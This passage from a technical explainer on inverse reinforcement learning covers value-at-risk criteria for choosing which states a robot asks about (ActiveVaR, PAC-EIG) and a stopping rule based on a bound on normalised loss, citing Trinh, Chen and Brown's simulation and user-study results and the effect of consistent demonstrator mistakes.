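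In the table-setting task, a robot learned to put a vase in the centre of a table without placing it on other objects, and to put a spoon in a bowl. It generated 50 random arrangements and asked about the one with the highest value at risk, measured as the distance between its own placement and the best placement under each plausible reward. Over 100 simulated trials, the robot made smaller errors this way than with random questions, which were again the only comparison. The value at risk stayed above the actual worst error and came closer to it as the robot received more demonstrations.

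### Where value at risk goes wrong

Value at risk does not account for losses beyond the chosen level. If the policy would lose 1,000 under 4% of the plausible rewards and nothing under the rest, its value at risk at level 0.95 is zero. The user must therefore still choose the level α, but it is easier to interpret than w_p because it represents how much risk the user accepts.

The measure can also lead the learner to ask about the wrong state. As Bajgar and colleagues note, the loss from a starting state may come from a decision further along the route, where a question would be more informative. Suppose a corridor leads at random to one of two junctions. At each junction, the learned policy would lose 10 under 4% of the plausible rewards, a different 4% in each case. The value at risk at level 0.95 is zero at both junctions. From the corridor, however, the policy has some expected loss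 under 8% of the rewards, so the value at risk there is positive (4.5 if the junctions are one step away and γ is 0.9). The learner therefore asks about the corridor, where only one action is sensible, so the answer changes nothing and the learner asks about it again.

Bajgar and colleagues' PAC-EIG avoids such traps because it evaluates the policy's choice in each state separately. Its PAC condition is nearly the same as a limit on value at risk. On their 10 by 10 grid, ActiveVaR did about as well as the unweighted PAC-EIG but worse than the weighted version.

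ActiveVaR, the criterion based on lost reward, is still useful in newer work. In QVIRL's Lunar Lander test, it beat choosing questions at random. The learner began with one expert run and could ask about any of 100 states sampled from other expert runs. Each answer was ten more steps of expert play.

### Deciding when demonstrations suffice

A learner that knows how much reward it might lose can also decide when to stop asking. ActiveVaR's limit is in units of reward, which are hard to interpret when the learner has inferred the reward itself. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore divide the loss by the difference between the best policy and a random one:

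normalised loss = (best value − learned policy's value) / (best value − random policy's value).

If the best policy is worth 10, a random one 2 and the learned one 9, the normalised loss is 1/8, or 12.5%. Tripling the reward or adding a constant to it at every step of an endless task does not change this percentage, so the measure, unlike G, does not depend on the reward's units.

The learner stops when an upper bound on the value at risk of the normalised loss is below the user's limit. It uses a bound because an estimate from a finite sample of rewards could be too low by chance. With 100 independent samples and α at 0.95, the 95th smallest loss would underestimate the value at risk about half the time. The learner instead uses the 99th smallest, which is at or above the true value at risk with at least 95% confidence.

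Trinh and colleagues compared this rule with two simpler ones on a grid, a driving task, Lunar Lander and a task in which a robot steers around lava. One stops when several demonstrations in a row leave the policy unchanged. The other holds back some demonstrations and stops when the policy reproduces all of them. In the grid and driving tasks, the new rule was almost always right about whether the policy was good enough, and it needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the held-back rule. The unchanged-policy rule needed slightly fewer than the new rule but was much less accurate. In the two continuous tasks, the new rule needed far fewer demonstrations than either of the simpler rules.

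Older guarantees are of little practical use by comparison. The bound from Abbeel and Ng's 2004 method would require about 1.6 million demonstrations to guarantee a normalised loss of at most 10% on a set of grid tasks. Trinh and colleagues' bound came close to zero after five or six demonstrations in a test on a 5 by 5 grid. Letting the learner choose its questions by value at risk reduced the number of states it needed by a further 13%.

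### Correct demonstrations that teach little

The amount of data can be a poor guide to how much the learner knows. Trinh and colleagues tested this by giving a learner either only informative or only ambiguous demonstrations, with a limit of 50% on the normalised loss. The ambiguous demonstrations were optimal but revealed little about what the demonstrator wanted, because they either repeated an earlier demonstration or would have been right in many different environments. The learner requested more demonstrations before stopping when they were ambiguous.

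A rule that requires the policy to stop changing would work badly here, since repeated demonstrations are likely to leave the policy unchanged. F has a similar weakness, because it keeps falling as recordings of RIGHT in the same state accumulate, even if the learner still cannot infer why the demonstrator goes RIGHT. Possible loss remains high as long as plausible rewards favor different actions in other states.

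Trinh and colleagues also ran a study with 11 participants, who taught a simulated robot in the grid and driving tasks without knowing which stopping rule it was using. Afterwards they rated from 1 to 5 how well its policy matched their intentions.

| Stopping rule | States demonstrated, grid | Rating, grid | States demonstrated, driving | Rating, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on normalised loss | 22% | 4.31 | 25% | 4.15 |
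| Policy stops changing | 45% | 3.47 | 69% | 3.00 |
| Policy matches held-back demonstrations | 64% | 4.00 | 60% | 4.00 |

The reduction in demonstrated states was statistically significant in both tasks, but the differences in ratings were not. The new rule needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than in the simulations. Trinh and colleagues suggest that people chose more informative examples than the simulated demonstrator, which picked states at random.

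### Consistent mistakes again

The participants made mistakes in 14% of their demonstrations on the grid and 8% in the driving task. In a separate simulation, the rule stayed more than 95% accurate until about 30% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. This is encouraging for occasional errors, but the simulation varied how many demonstrations were wrong without varying whether the errors formed a consistent pattern.

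Suppose only two rewards are plausible in state D, one that makes RIGHT better than DOWN by 1 and one that makes DOWN better by 1. The learner starts with equal belief in both and uses a Boltzmann model with β = 1. Each recorded DOWN multiplies the odds in favour of DOWN by about 2.7. After three of them, the probability that RIGHT is better is 4.7%, which is below 5%, so the value at risk of going DOWN is already zero at level 0.95. Even a learner that began 99% sure that RIGHT was better would put the probability at only 0.4% after ten DOWNs. It would not ask about D, and a stopping rule based on possible loss would classify the state as safe.

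Trusting the demonstrator less would help. With β at 0.1, the probability that RIGHT is better is still 27% after ten DOWNs, so going DOWN still risks losing 1, and the learner has a reason to ask. But the learner would be just as slow to accept correct demonstrations, needing 30 consistent recordings instead of three to push the probability of the alternative below 5%.

Trinh and colleagues suggest estimating the demonstrator's reliability in a calibration stage before the real demonstrations begin, and setting β accordingly. A demonstrator who makes the same mistake every time in one kind of state, but is reliable everywhere else, would get a high β unless the calibration tasks included that kind of state.
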